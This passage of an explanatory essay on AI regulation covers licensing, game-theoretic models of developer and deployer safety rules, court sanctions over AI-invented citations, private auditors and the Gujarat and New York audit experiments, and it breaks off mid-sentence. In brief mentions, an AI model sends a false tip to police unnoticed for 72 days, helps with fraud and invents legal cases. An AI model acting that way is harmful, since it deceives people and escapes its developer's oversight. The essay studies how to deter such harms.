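Driverless cars usually cause harm in public. Witnesses saw the Waymo cars on the freeway, and the Cruise accident had a victim and was captured on video. But when Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, its developer took 72 days to notice, and a model that helps someone commit fraud may leave no sign that AI was involved. A licensing authority for general-purpose models would therefore have to rely more on companies' logs and reports than the DMV does, and the DMV found even its limited reliance on Cruise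 to be a problem.

Cars also do one job, which makes their record easier to measure. According to the Assembly's analysis, Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, enough to compare its rate of common accidents with that of human drivers. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a good record in one is weak evidence about the others. Rare failures are even harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, a regulator needs about 30,000 representative uses with no failures. It cannot run such a trial if one failure would be a catastrophe.

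Permits can also be revoked for models that run on a developer's own servers, because a government can order the developer to switch a model off, much as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. But hospitals or banks that had built the model into their work would lose it too, which would make the regulator reluctant to act. The threat of revocation becomes less believable the longer a model has been in use, so restrictions are easier to impose early. For a model that anyone can download, the decision to release it is effectively final, so Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting applies fully.

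The DMV could also limit its ban to freeways. The closest equivalent for a general-purpose model would be to ban certain uses, such as controlling a power grid, and let others continue. This would keep each checklist short and keep out fewer acceptable systems. A car company can program its cars to avoid freeways, but the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot tell what a customer is using it for.

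According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the California DMV's jurisdiction overlaps with that of the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether companies may charge passengers. A company that wants to run a paid service needs approval from both. If two agencies each independently approved 20% of unsafe systems and rejected 10% of safe ones, only 4% of unsafe systems would get both approvals, but 19% of safe systems would be rejected by at least one agency.

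The overlap helped in the Cruise case, since another agency told the DMV about the car's second movement. One agency's power to stop the cars immediately, without waiting for the others to agree, seems to matter more than having a single regulator. A robotaxi company has to put its cars on California's roads to earn money there, but an AI developer can serve customers from abroad. A country that wants to enforce an AI licence may therefore have to block foreign models or penalise the local businesses that use them.

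## Should the rules bind developers, deployers or users?

A government that cannot regulate a foreign developer can still regulate the local deployers that build products on the developer's model. Regulating products also seems sensible because a model's risks depend on what people use it for, and a chatbot that screens patients needs safeguards that a grammar checker does not. But a weak safety rule that binds only deployers can leave products less safe than no rule at all, as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows.

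### A rule that backfires

In their model, a developer first adds some safety to a general-purpose model. A deployer then adds more while turning the model into a product. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If the developer raises safety from zero to $x$ and the deployer raises it from $x$ to $y$, they earn

$$\text{developer: } \delta r y - x^2, \qquad \text{deployer: } (1-\delta) r y - (y-x)^2.$$

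Here $r$ is the revenue per unit of final safety and $\delta$ is the developer's share of it. Costs are squared because each improvement is harder than the last.

Suppose $r$ is 2 and the companies split the revenue equally, so each receives 1 per unit of safety. A company that has added an amount $a$ pays about $2a$ per unit for the next small improvement, so it stops at 0.5, where that cost equals the 1 it receives. Each company adds 0.5, so final safety is 1.0 and each earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

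Now the regulator requires deployers to sell only products with a safety of at least 0.8. Products already exceed this minimum, but the rule lets the developer skip safety work altogether, because the deployer has to make up the difference. The developer earns 0.8 and spends nothing, which beats 0.75. The deployer is left with 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is better than leaving the market. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

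Before the rule, the developer would not have gained by skipping safety work. A deployer starting from zero would have added only 0.5, so the developer would have earned 0.5.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the deployer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
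| 0.5 from the developer, 0.8 from the deployer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the developer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| 1 from the developer, 2 from the deployer | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The regulator can prevent the fall by also requiring the developer to reach 0.5, though a minimum of 0.23 would be enough. A developer that stopped at 0.23 would earn 0.8 − 0.053, or just under 0.75, so it would rather add 0.5 as before.

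Binding only the developer also raises safety in this example, but the developer pays for the improvement while the deployer gets much of the benefit. Laufer and colleagues warn that such a rule could let deployers with risky products avoid responsibility for safety.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where strict rules for both companies make both richer. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the resulting revenue, so both add too little. They could promise each other to add more, but the deployer moves last and would save money by breaking its promise. A legal minimum makes the promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

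### When the backfiring stops

In the example, only minimums between 0.75 and 1.0 backfire. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by adding 0.5 as usual. At 1.0 or above, the product must be at least as safe as before. The range depends on how the companies split revenue. If the developer keeps 80%, minimums above about 0.61 backfire, and if it keeps 20%, only those above 0.9 do. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum will backfire.

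The damage may be small if the companies can renegotiate. After learning of the 0.8 minimum, they could earn more in total by cutting the developer's share to just under 40%. The developer would then save less by skipping safety work, so it would add almost 0.4 of safety rather than none, and final safety would return to 1.0. If the companies always chose the split that maximised their joint earnings, only minimums above about 0.88 would backfire. Laufer and colleagues allow this bargaining, and in their main worked example a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

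In another simulation, one developer supplied three deployers with different products. A minimum of 1.2 for the deployers made two of the three products less safe and lowered the total. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer avoided this.

The result depends more on two assumptions than on the numbers. The first is that customers pay for safety. If they don't, as when the harms fall on strangers, neither company adds any safety voluntarily, so a rule for deployers has no voluntary effort to undermine. The second is that a deployer can make up for any safety work the developer skips. A deployer can filter a model's answers, but it may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. If only the developer can make the model safe, deployers bound by a safety rule will refuse to build on an unsafe one, and the developer will have to improve it to make any sales.

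### Where the law puts the duty

The EU's AI Act binds companies at several points in the supply chain. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give deployers the information they need. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act sets separate requirements for companies that build high-risk products, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, and lighter ones for the organisations that use those products. This resembles the combination that works best in the game-theoretic model. However, most of the developers' duties are to assess and document rather than to reach a set level of safety, so a developer could comply and still leave much of the safety work to deployers.

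American rules tend to bind one party at a time. California's SB 53 applies to large developers. New York City's law on hiring software applies to employers and employment agencies, but not to the companies that make the software. Courts punish lawyers who file documents containing cases invented by AI.

### Users who check

Users can also help enforce safety by refusing to use unsafe products. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who tend to copy whichever behaviour has the highest payoff. Regulators have to spend money to regulate well, so they need a reason to do it. Safe development could emerge if the government rewarded good regulators and the AI was not too risky for users. It could also emerge if users adopted AI only when regulators were doing their job and regulating did not cost too much.

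In that model, a user decides only once whether to adopt an AI system. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead models a user who deals with the same developer over many rounds, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users always adopt the AI without checking, and some never adopt it. A third group checks every round and stops using the AI if it was unsafe. A fourth checks every round until it has seen several safe rounds in a row, and only occasionally after that. A fifth becomes distrustful after several unsafe rounds and then checks only occasionally whether the developer has improved.

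In the researchers' standard example, the interaction lasts ten rounds. A developer earns 4 from each round in which a user adopts its AI. Safety costs 0.5 per round, and the penalty for supplying unsafe AI is 0.1. The developer's average earnings per round are therefore:

| Developer | User who never checks | User who checks every round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe | 3.9 | 0.39 |

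The unsafe developer earns only 0.39 from the checking user because that user leaves after the first round. If a fraction $k$ of users check and the rest never do, safe development pays better when

$$3.5 > 0.39k + 3.9(1-k),$$

which means that $k$ must be above about 11%. A fairly small group of vigilant users can therefore protect everyone else, even though the penalty is far below the cost of safety.

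The trouble is that each user would rather leave the checking to others. An unsafe product costs a trusting user 0.8 per round, whereas a checking user suffers this only once in ten rounds, for an average of 0.08. Checking therefore saves 0.72 per round if the developer is unsafe and nothing if it is safe. If a check costs $\varepsilon$ and a share $u$ of developers are unsafe, checking every round is better than blind trust only when

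$$u > \frac{\varepsilon}{0.72}.$$

If a check costs 0.1, checking is worthwhile only once about 14% of developers are unsafe. If it costs 0.5, the threshold rises to 69%. If it costs more than 0.72, checking every round never beats blind trust. So when nearly all developers are safe, users save money by not checking. Once fewer than 11% of users still check, developers can save money by cutting safety.

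Occasional checks reduce this problem. A user who checks the first three rounds, finds them safe, and then checks one round in four makes an average of 4.75 checks in ten rounds with a safe developer. That is less than half as many as checking every round, but the user is slower to notice if the developer later changes its behaviour.

Simulations by Bashir and colleagues followed this pattern. When the cost of checking was low, developers settled on safe development. At a cost of 0.5, the population swung between safe and unsafe development. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers cut safety, and users then abandoned the AI. In another version, users learned from their own experience instead of copying others and sometimes tried different strategies at random. Enough of them kept checking to sustain safe development at higher costs, though at a cost of 2 safe development usually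 collapsed in this version too.

### How large a penalty makes checking unnecessary?

In the example, safety costs a developer 0.5, so a penalty above 0.5 makes safety the better choice even when every user trusts the developer blindly. A developer in the model pays the penalty every time a user adopts its unsafe AI, so the figure represents an expected penalty rather than the size of a fine.

Bashir and colleagues' equations support a narrower claim than their conclusion that neither regulation nor blind trust is enough by itself. A large enough penalty keeps a safe market safe even if users never check the products, but it may not rescue a market that users have abandoned. A developer with no customers pays no penalty and has no reason to spend money on safety, and users have no reason to return while the products are unsafe. Easy checks can help by letting users try a product again without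 risking much.

The model also assumes that a check reveals whether the AI is safe and that users suffer the harm if it isn't. Many users could not detect a hidden flaw in an AI system. Others may not want to avoid a product that works well for them but harms someone else. If unsafe AI is still useful to its users and the penalty is below the cost of safety, the model can settle into a state where everyone uses unsafe AI. Users are therefore more promising monitors of a bad travel chatbot than of an AI system that helps people commit fraud.

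### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers can easily check some of what AI tells them, such as whether a case exists. If they don't, they waste the court's and their opponents' time, and their client may lose the case. In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after lawyers cited cases invented by ChatGPT and then misled the court about them. Many courts have since punished lawyers for similar filings, and these penalties are among the best-documented attempts to discipline AI users.

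*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). In 933 of the cases, someone had cited a real source for a claim it did not support, so checking that a cited case exists does not catch every error.

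Most of the cases are American. A separate British tracker listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

Vaquill AI, a legal data company, broke down the American entries in Charlotin's list on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 so far in 2026.

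### From a small fine to a lost case

Most fines are modest, with a median of $3,000 among the 158 cases involving American lawyers that have a recorded dollar amount. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, found individual federal penalties of $250 to $7,500, although some courts also made lawyers pay their opponents' legal fees. In a recent mild case, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The fines were $3,000. The third lawyer had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors.

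The largest American amount was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Vaquill AI's amounts include legal fees as well as fines. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the country's highest figure.

Courts can also impose penalties that hurt a lawyer far more than a fine does. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. Another judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case is a strong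 deterrent, but it may punish a client who did not know the lawyer was using AI.

Several courts have said that they would have punished lawyers less if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. This works like the discount for self-reporting, except that the lawyer usually admits the problem after someone else has noticed it. Federal Rule 11, which American judges often use in these cases, can be even more lenient. If an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing the document within 21 days. A lawyer who expects to be caught this way risks little by not checking. Rodriguez proposes removing this grace period for invented citations and giving judges more freedom to make lawyers compensate the other side. Judges can already begin proceedings themselves, without a grace period.

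### Did tougher sanctions reduce the filings?

Recorded cases involving lawyers in the United States reached 361 by about 10 October, a pace of roughly 465 a year, which is more than twice the 2025 total. Rodriguez concludes that current sanctions have failed to deter lawyers.

More lawyers were also using AI, so the number of cases could have risen even if the rate of misconduct fell. The American Bar Association's surveys found that 11% of lawyers used AI in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Rodriguez cites a different survey in which 54% of lawyers at American private firms were using generative AI in 2025. These surveys are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the number of lawyers using AI grew about fivefold in two years, far less than the roughly fiftyfold growth in recorded cases.

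If 54% of lawyers used AI in 2025, that share can grow by a factor of at most 1.85 in 2026, to 100%. The pace of recorded cases has grown by a factor of about 2.2. Cases per lawyer using AI have therefore probably risen, although each of those lawyers may also have used it for more documents.

Better detection could explain some of the increase. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But Charlotin's list depends on court decisions, and a court is unlikely to reopen an old case just to check its citations. Courts and lawyers are also checking citations more closely now. The ABA Journal describes a Minnesota court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. The court said lawyers must do at least a basic check of the other side's cases.

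Courts also punish filings only after a delay. The Delaware judge was ruling on a document filed the year before, so sanctions imposed in between came too late to prevent it. And although the largest penalties have grown, a typical fine in 2026 was still close to those of 2023, so these figures don't show what would happen if courts routinely imposed severe penalties. A better test would compare courts that raised their penalties with similar courts that did not. Oregon might be a good place to start, because its Court of Appeals introduced a fixed scale of charges for each violation in December 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*.

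Small fines might fail because the expected penalty is less than the cost of checking citations. As a rough calculation, suppose that checking a document's citations takes two hours and costs the lawyer $600. If one unchecked document in ten contains an invented case, and someone catches half of these, the chance of punishment is 5%. A $3,000 fine then has an expected cost of $150, and the fine would have to exceed $12,000 to make checking worthwhile. A suspension that cost the lawyer $100,000 in income would be more than enough if courts imposed it every time, but Vaquill AI found that only 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases involved any professional sanction.

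Paying whoever finds the error could also raise the chance of detection. The New York lawyer in Law360's report had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI. If courts regularly awarded such costs, opponents would have a financial reason to check citations, and the courts would not have to do all the checking themselves.

### Making the check cheaper

The calculation assumes that lawyers know the risk, but some may have believed that their software was reliable. A penalty has little effect on a lawyer who sees no reason to check the output. Demir cites a test in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

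Demir also tested whether AI could do some of the checking. Ten AI models had to pick, from a list of possible answers, the legal ruling a court was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had removed the right ruling, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six chat models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those cases. The other four were "decision models", which give a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The most cautious of these made the same mistake 30% of the time, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the questions where the right ruling was listed.

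Accepting a chat model's answers only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations. The decision models cost only a few cents per thousand questions, so this second check adds almost no expense beyond the time a person spends reviewing disagreements. In Bashir and colleagues' terms, it lowers the cost of checking, which may do more to keep lawyers vigilant than a slightly larger fine.

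Cheaper checks would matter even more to people without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. Many could not pay a large fine, and few go to court often enough to learn from a small one. A developer could help all of them at once by making its AI look up each case before citing it. Courts that punish only users give developers no direct reason to do this, although lawyers who fear sanctions may pay more for a tool that checks its citations.

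## Who checks the auditors?

Checking whether an AI developer's safeguards work takes specialists with access to its models, and governments have to compete with AI companies to hire them. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed leaving the checks to private regulators. The government would choose the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to make sure AI companies achieve them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for its business. American bills call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO).

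Under this arrangement, a legislature can decide how many deaths from driverless cars it will accept even if it doesn't know how to test their software. Private regulators can change their tests as soon as the models change. They can also win clients by finding a cheaper or better test, whereas a government agency gains little from inventing one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the IVO bill now before Congress for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law.

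Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that meets a private body's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with its models. The body would examine the whole company, because individual models change almost every week. Developers could stay out and remain open to these lawsuits, so a body that demanded too much would attract no members.

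Suppose that certification and the safeguards it requires cost $20 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $50 million in damages for misuse would join, while one that expects to pay $5 million would stay out. The scheme would therefore attract the developers that most need supervision. But certified developers no longer pay damages for misuse, so how careful they are depends on how strict the private body's requirements are.

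### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Suppose one certifier requires safeguards costing $10 million, and another would certify the same model without them. If both certificates give the same legal protection, the developer saves $10 million by choosing the second. The stricter certifier may be much better at finding faults, but that only loses it clients. Competition rewards leniency instead of skill unless the government can tell the two certifiers apart and withdraw the lenient one's licence.

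*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay from the Institute for Law and AI, objects to the current IVO plans because developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. Ball anticipates this problem, and his proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends IVOs by pointing out that companies in other high-stakes industries do not approve their own aircraft, drugs or accounts. The comparison with accounts offers limited reassurance, because public companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which had hidden billions of dollars of debt. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors.

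### Where the IVO laws stand

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require each of the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO to continually assess whether the developer was reducing catastrophic risk enough, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor. The bill was still in committee in early September. On 15 September, OpenAI backed parts of it, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessments, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

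A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed in 2026, and Virginia has asked a commission to study IVOs. Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in May that will run from July 2027 to June 2030 with up to five IVOs. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026), each IVO applies with its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it. A company sued over an injury or property damage can show the court its certificate, unless the company misled the IVO, acted recklessly or ignored a correction that the IVO required. The certificate does not help if the state takes the company to court.

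Connecticut can also withdraw an IVO's approval if a serious flaw in the IVO's methods lets a certified model cause the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. This gives an IVO a reason not to be lenient, but the penalty comes only after someone has been harmed and the harm has been traced to the model.

Fathom, the nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, now wants compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for other harms. It says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. So even the model's main advocate seems unsure about competition between certifiers when the risks are catastrophic.

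### Insurers instead of certifiers

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim loses $10 million a year on average, whereas a certifier that overlooks the same risk still collects its fee and somebody else bears the loss. LawAI adds that insurers profit from making customers safer, for example by offering training to drivers or tracking how they drive.

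Apart from the limits on cover, the main obstacle is that insurers cannot easily see what they insure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers do not know which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. AI insurers would probably need auditors too, but they could choose them and would lose money if they chose careless ones.

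### Paying auditors to stay alert

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to Han and colleagues' model of an AI race. These auditors are either diligent or lax. Diligence costs an auditor 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer, which must then slow down. A lax auditor spends nothing and catches nobody.

Developers can see how diligent their auditor is before they decide how to work. Some always work safely, some never do, and some work safely only if their auditor is diligent.

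The government can either pay auditors a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe developers, or pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from any who missed an unsafe developer. Bova and colleagues call the second option a vigilant incentive. The table shows what an auditor earns after costs.

| Developers | Bounty, diligent auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant incentive, diligent auditor | Vigilant incentive, lax auditor |
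|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if watched | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A bounty of 1.2 is too small to make diligence pay, even if every developer is unsafe, because diligence costs the auditor 1 and earns only 0.72 on average. If the government raises the bounty to 2, the average rises to 1.2, so auditors start looking for unsafe developers. Developers notice and begin to work safely. The auditors now catch nobody and lose 1 each, so they stop looking, and the developers who were safe only because auditors were watching go back to unsafe work. If one auditor becomes diligent again, its developers immediately behave and it loses 1. A larger bounty would not help, since the auditor would never collect it.

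The vigilant incentive solves this problem. When developers are safe only if watched, a lax auditor must return its payment and ends up with nothing, while a diligent one makes its developers work safely, keeps its payment of 1.2 and has 0.2 left after costs. Auditors therefore have a reason to stay diligent even though they never catch anyone.

This stops working if developers become safe whether or not they are watched. That can happen by chance, because a developer with a diligent auditor earns the same whether it is always safe or safe only when watched. A lax auditor then earns 1.2 and a diligent one 0.2, so auditors relax until some developer discovers that it can get away with unsafe work. In Bova and colleagues' simulations of dangerous races, auditors were lax and developers unsafe under the bounty. Under the vigilant incentive, many auditors were diligent, but not all.

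The vigilant incentive also relies on the government to discover what auditors miss. Suppose that it discovers a share $d$ of the misses, that a share $q$ of developers are safe only if watched, and that the rest are always safe. If diligence costs $c$ and the payment is $g$, a diligent auditor earns $g-c$ and a lax one earns $g(1-qd)$ on average. Diligence pays only if

$$g > \frac{c}{qd}.$$

If every developer is safe only when watched and the government discovers every miss by the auditors, the payment must exceed the cost of diligence. If half of the developers are safe only when watched and the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the payment must be more than eight times that cost. Bova and colleagues warn against very generous payments because they would also keep auditors diligent in races with little risk, which would slow developers down unnecessarily. They make an exception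 for AI that could do great harm to outsiders.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A government can also discover bad audits by repeating some of them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

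The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator made several changes:

- The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a genuine audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and measured the emissions again.
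- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from picking better auditors.

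The factories under the new system also reduced their emissions, by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollution. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from honest audits because the regulator could close them or cut off their power and water. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors its general rule in 2015.

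The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the reward for leniency. Repeat measurements made it risky for auditors to skip the work. They also avoid a weakness of the vigilant incentive. An auditor who invents a reading for a clean factory will probably get the number wrong, so auditors have a reason to do the work even if every factory complies.

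An AI regulator could easily copy the first two changes by assigning IVOs at random and paying them from a levy on developers. If there were only a few IVOs, though, a developer would soon know them all. Repeat checks are harder to copy, because two experts may reasonably disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas two engineers can measure the same chimney. A second team could rerun the first team's tests and catch invented results, but it would also repeat any mistake in the choice of tests.

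### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 with almost none of the protections tested in Gujarat. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit on their websites, and tell applicants about the tools. The employer chooses the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the result.

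The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 42/50, or 0.84. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, and the lawmakers who wrote it hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools.

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

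A broader search, reported in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and had found only 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automation.

### Why silence means nothing

The law applies only if a tool is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer that says it gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview does not need an audit, even if its managers mostly follow the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

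An employer without a published audit might therefore have no automated tool, have one that it believes the law does not cover, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those that had broken the law.

This also means that applicants can infer little from an employer's silence, contrary to the usual argument that silence reveals a bad result. Suppose that of 100 employers, 50 have no tool that the law covers, 40 have a fair one and 10 have a biased one. If all 40 with fair tools publish their audits, 60 employers are silent, and one in six of those has a biased tool. If only 5 publish, about the rate in the study, 95 are silent and 10.5% of them have a biased tool, compared with 10% of all employers.

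Published audits can also mislead. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 4 of them. The true ratio would be 0.77, but the audit would still show 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often be hiding ratios below 0.8. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see how the tools work.

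### What the city found

New York City relies on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, but an applicant who never hears about a tool cannot complain about it. In a December 2025 audit of that enforcement, 75% of the state comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

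The city had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including training its staff and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

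### Fines and lawsuits

Fines under the law run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation. One violation that lasted a whole year would cost at most $547,500, although the law leaves unclear whether each applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. If the city notices one violation in 17, as its review of the 32 companies suggests, the expected penalty is at most about $32,000. For most employers it is far lower, because the city is unlikely to review them at all.

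Publishing a bad audit can cost much more, because rejected applicants and federal agencies can use it as evidence of discrimination. If publishing adds a 10% chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit, it costs the employer $200,000 on average. Even at the maximum fine, the city would have to punish 37% of violators to make publishing cheaper than hiding the audit. At $500 a day, a year of fines comes to $182,500, so hiding the audit would be cheaper even if punishment were certain.

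Employers seem to have reached similar conclusions. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market have ratios below that level. One employer had taken down an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8. It gave no reason, and may simply have stopped using the tool.

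Higher fines would help only if the city could tell who was breaking the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises the study, suggests that the law should cover every tool that performs a certain function, such as ranking applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. It also suggests a central database of audits. The city could check this against customer lists from the vendors that lease out these tools to find employers that had not published an audit. It would need new powers to demand the lists, and many vendors are outside its jurisdiction.

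## Does shutting out a rule-breaker work?

Fines and audits depend on a regulator, but other companies can sometimes punish a rule-breaker themselves by refusing to deal with it. Exclusion means denying an actor something it needs, such as chips, model access, data, customers or collaborators. Nobody has to collect a fine, but the gatekeeper (whoever controls access) usually gives something up by refusing.

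### Slowing down an unsafe rival

Han and colleagues added sanctions of this kind to their model of an AI race. In their standard example, two safe developers each earn 51 per round, while an unsafe developer earns 76.2 against a safe one. In the new version, sanctioners always work safely but slow down any rival that worked unsafely in the previous round, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Sanctioning takes effort, so it slows the sanctioner too.

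Safe work normally has a speed of 1 and unsafe work a speed of 1.5. The table shows what happens when a sanctioner races an unsafe developer and the chance of disaster is 0.5.

| Sanctioner slows itself by | Sanctioner slows rival by | Result | Sanctioner earns per round | Unsafe rival earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rival wins in 67 rounds | 0.6 | 76.2 |
| 1 | 1 | Rival wins in 198 rounds | −1.0 | 27.2 |
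| 1.5 | 1.5 | Nobody ever finishes | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Sanctioner wins in 111 rounds | 91.7 | 1.4 |

The rival would earn 51 per round by working safely alongside a sanctioner, so all three sanctions make safe work its better choice. In the second row, the sanctioner stops its own progress and still loses, but the rival takes three times as long to win. That sanction deters the rival only because the model counts earnings per round. Over the whole race, the rival would expect about 5,400 from unsafe work and 5,100 from safe work, so a developer that cared about winning but not about how soon would still choose unsafe work.

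If a sanction slows both developers by the same amount $z$, and $z$ is less than the unsafe speed $s$, the race lasts $R=(W-z)/(s-z)$ rounds. When the prize is large, sanctioners then spread more easily than unsafe developers if

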